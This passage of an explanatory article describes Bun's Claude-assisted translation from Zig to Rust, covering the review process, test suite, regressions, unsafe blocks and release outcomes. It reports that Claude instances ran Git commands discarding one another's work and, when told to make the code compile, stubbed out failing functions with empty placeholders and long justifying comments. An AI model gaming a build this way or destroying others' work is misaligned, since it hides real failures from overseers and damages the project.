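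Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Claude also went through every data structure and recorded how long each field's memory had to remain valid, which Rust code often has to state explicitly. Other instances of Claude reviewed both documents, and Sumner also read them.

The trial run covered three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version, two compared its behaviour with the Zig code's and checked it against the guide, and another applied their corrections. Sumner then extended the process to all the files, with up to about 64 instances working at once.

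Some problems appeared only at that scale. Within about two minutes, instances were running Git commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says both problems stopped within hours.

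Sumner calls these checks adversarial reviews. The reviewer works in a separate conversation, sees the diff but none of the author's reasoning, and is told to assume the code is wrong. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a pipe, a channel between two programs. The library closes pipes a moment later, but Rust's automatic cleanup, one of the features that had attracted Sumner to the language, freed the pipe's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled because Rust can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

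### A test suite that works in either language

Bun's developers had written their tests in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The tests run on the finished program, so the same suite could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it contained 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions, each comparing a result with an expected value.

Two days after the first full run on the project's build service, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the translation on 14 May, 11 days after starting, once every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. He also checked that the tests were really running. The merge added 1,009,272 lines.

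At Anthropic's public prices, the model use up to that point would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that the work would otherwise have taken three engineers about a year, but says the team would never have done it that way because they would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features.

The translation also fixed bugs, and by July Sumner had counted 128 in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed. In one test, which bundled a small project 2,000 times in the same process, the Zig version ended up using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB. The two versions could have produced identical files, so comparing their output wouldn't have revealed the leak.

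### Nineteen regressions

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions from the translation, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. One involved an assertion inside the program, a condition that should always be true. Here it is in simplified form:

```zig
// Zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
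```

```rust
// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

In both versions, evaluating the condition also adds a file to a list that Bun's development server uses to update a page after an edit. Zig evaluates the condition in every build, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of release builds, the kind that users install. In those builds the file was never added to the list, so live updates failed in some React projects. The bug would not have appeared in a debug build.

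The call has to happen outside the assertion:

```rust
let index = graph.insert_stale(file)?;
debug_assert!(index == expected);
```

Another regression affected UTF-16 text files, which store text in two-byte units. If a file had an odd number of bytes after its opening marker, the Zig version ignored the last byte, but the Rust version used a library function that stopped the whole program. The developers fixed the Rust version by making it ignore the last byte too.

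Colour markers caused a smaller fault. Bun's Zig code converted the markers in a message before inserting package names, whereas the Rust code inserted the names first. This garbled the end of some messages, so the package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`. The fix was a Rust macro, which can process the markers at compile time.

One regression came from a placeholder value rather than a difference between the languages. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, which held 2,048 names each in the Zig version. Claude set this to 64 and marked it as temporary in a comment, but nobody replaced it before the merge. This lowered the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Those projects then hit an off-by-one error that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

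### What critics said about the tests and the review

Some developers objected that the team had changed old tests so the Rust version would pass, according to heise's *AI Porting*. Sumner reports that the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but that doesn't rule out edits.

Some of the test edits may have been reasonable. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because reading the file used to exhaust the memory available for nested calls. The Rust version uses less of that memory, so it read the whole file and failed the test. Accepting the new result would be sensible, but somebody has to decide that for each changed test. A separate list of the changed tests would have helped outsiders check these decisions without searching a million-line diff.

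Nobody could have read the whole diff before the merge, because that would have meant reading about 64 lines a minute, day and night, for 11 days. Sumner says he read a lot of the Rust code beside the Zig original and checked that the reviewing instances were catching differences and enforcing the guide. His account contradicts a critic in the online discussion *Bun Rust rewrite*, who said the code had "no eyeballs on it", but Sumner doesn't say what share he read.

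The critic would have preferred an ordinary translation program, which converts the same construct in the same way every time. If it handled assertions wrongly, it would do so throughout the code, and correcting one rule would fix every instance. It also wouldn't leave a temporary number in one place. But such tools often produce code that is hard to maintain, and Sumner wanted his team to recognise the new code.

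Kling worked on a much smaller scale and directed each step himself. In a June statement quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that the people who introduce changes to Ladybird must be the ones "who will answer for the consequences".

### Unsafe Rust

Rust's compiler can't check some operations, such as following a pointer supplied by a C library. Programmers put these in blocks marked `unsafe` and are responsible for making sure they are safe. The day after the merge, *slopcoding at 90k github stars* counted more than 13,000 such blocks in 56% of Bun's Rust files. Deno, a similar program written in Rust, had about 3,000 in 27% of its files. Relative to the amount of code, Bun had about twice as many.

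According to Sumner's July figures, about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5%, are inside unsafe blocks. He says 78% of the blocks are a single line that handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. He expects the number to fall as the team refactors the code, although Bun will always need more of these blocks than a program written only in Rust.

A mistake in one unsafe block can corrupt memory that ordinary code uses, so the 3.5% figure doesn't mean the rest is safe. *99.8% test coverage, 0.2% undefined behavior* (2026) describes a GitHub issue from the day after the merge, which reported that the code failed basic checks with Miri and let safe Rust cause undefined behaviour. When that happens, the language no longer guarantees what the program will do.

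Miri runs Rust code and reports undefined behaviour. According to Rust's documentation, a report from Miri means the code is faulty, but a clean result applies only to that run. Bun's team now uses Miri on a growing part of the code.

In *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, a discussion among programmers, someone converting several large C and C++ programs replied to the critics that translated code always starts out with heavy use of `unsafe`, because the originals don't follow Rust's rules. If so, the safety benefits depend on refactoring after the translation, and each refactoring edit could also change behaviour.

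AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) notes that the team could instead have reorganised the Zig code around clearer rules for memory, and concludes that nobody knows whether this would have been cheaper than translating it to Rust.

### After deployment

Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, about a month after the merge. Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

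Prisma (2026), a database company, reports its experience as an outside user. Its hosting service had leaked memory on Bun 1.3, and its database connections didn't recover after a virtual machine had paused. The preview of the Rust version handled both cases, and Prisma launched the service on it. This is good evidence that the new version fixed those problems, but weaker evidence that nothing else broke, since Prisma was looking for fixes to particular failures.

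*Bun 1.4* (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026), released on 20 August, was the first stable release with the Rust code. Its release notes list over 2,900 fixed issues, up to 35% lower memory use and many new features. Willison remarked that the notes played down the translation. The team had also changed how Bun allocates memory, so not all of the improvement is due to the translation.

Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) fixed at least 13 further regressions from 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and some computers on a VPN couldn't look up hostnames. The release notes don't show which of these regressions came from the translation. At least one may not have, because it concerned arrays that contain themselves, which Bun probably leaves to its C++ JavaScript engine. The 19 regressions from July are therefore only those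 known at the time, and the final number is unclear.

### What each check can miss

The next table shows how the two methods would treat the same differences.

| Difference in the new version | Compare internal output | Run external tests |
|---|---|---|
| Registers in another order, same results | rejected | accepted |
| Wrong result for rare syntax | found if a compared script uses it | found if a test uses it and checks the result |
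| Old fault copied into the new code | accepted | accepted, unless a test covers it |
| Lower limit on project size | found if an input is large enough | found if a test is large enough |
| Memory leak | accepted | found if a test measures memory |

Comparing internal output needs no expected results, so Kling could test his translation on every website he visited. But the method covers only the scripts that both versions process, and it forces the new version to keep much of the old design. External tests let developers change the design, but each test checks only what its author chose to check, so even 1.4 million assertions can miss a failure on a large project or on a text file with an odd number of bytes.

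Bun's developers could have used Ladybird's method for parts such as the bundler, which turns one set of files into another. They could have run the old and new versions on thousands of public projects and compared the results automatically. Testing both versions on randomly generated files would have easily exposed the UTF-16 fault, since about half of the files with the right opening marker would have an odd number of bytes. Servers are harder to compare because timing and network traffic vary from run to run.

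Both methods depend on the reference being correct. If the C++ front end had handled some piece of JavaScript incorrectly, Kling's rule would have required the Rust version to make the same mistake. The test262 results reduce this risk because those tests are based on the language standard rather than on Ladybird's output.

Bun's own tests record what its developers expected, including any mistaken expectations. Bun aims to behave like Node.js, the most widely used program of its kind, so its team also runs Node's tests as an outside reference. Bun passed 1,450 Node test files in version 1.2.0 and 3,743 in 1.4.0. Many of the 3,743 were new in 1.4, so they couldn't have shown whether the translation preserved behaviour that Bun's earlier tests didn't cover.

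Before translating a program that has few tests, a team can record how it behaves on real inputs, although the recordings will also include its bugs.
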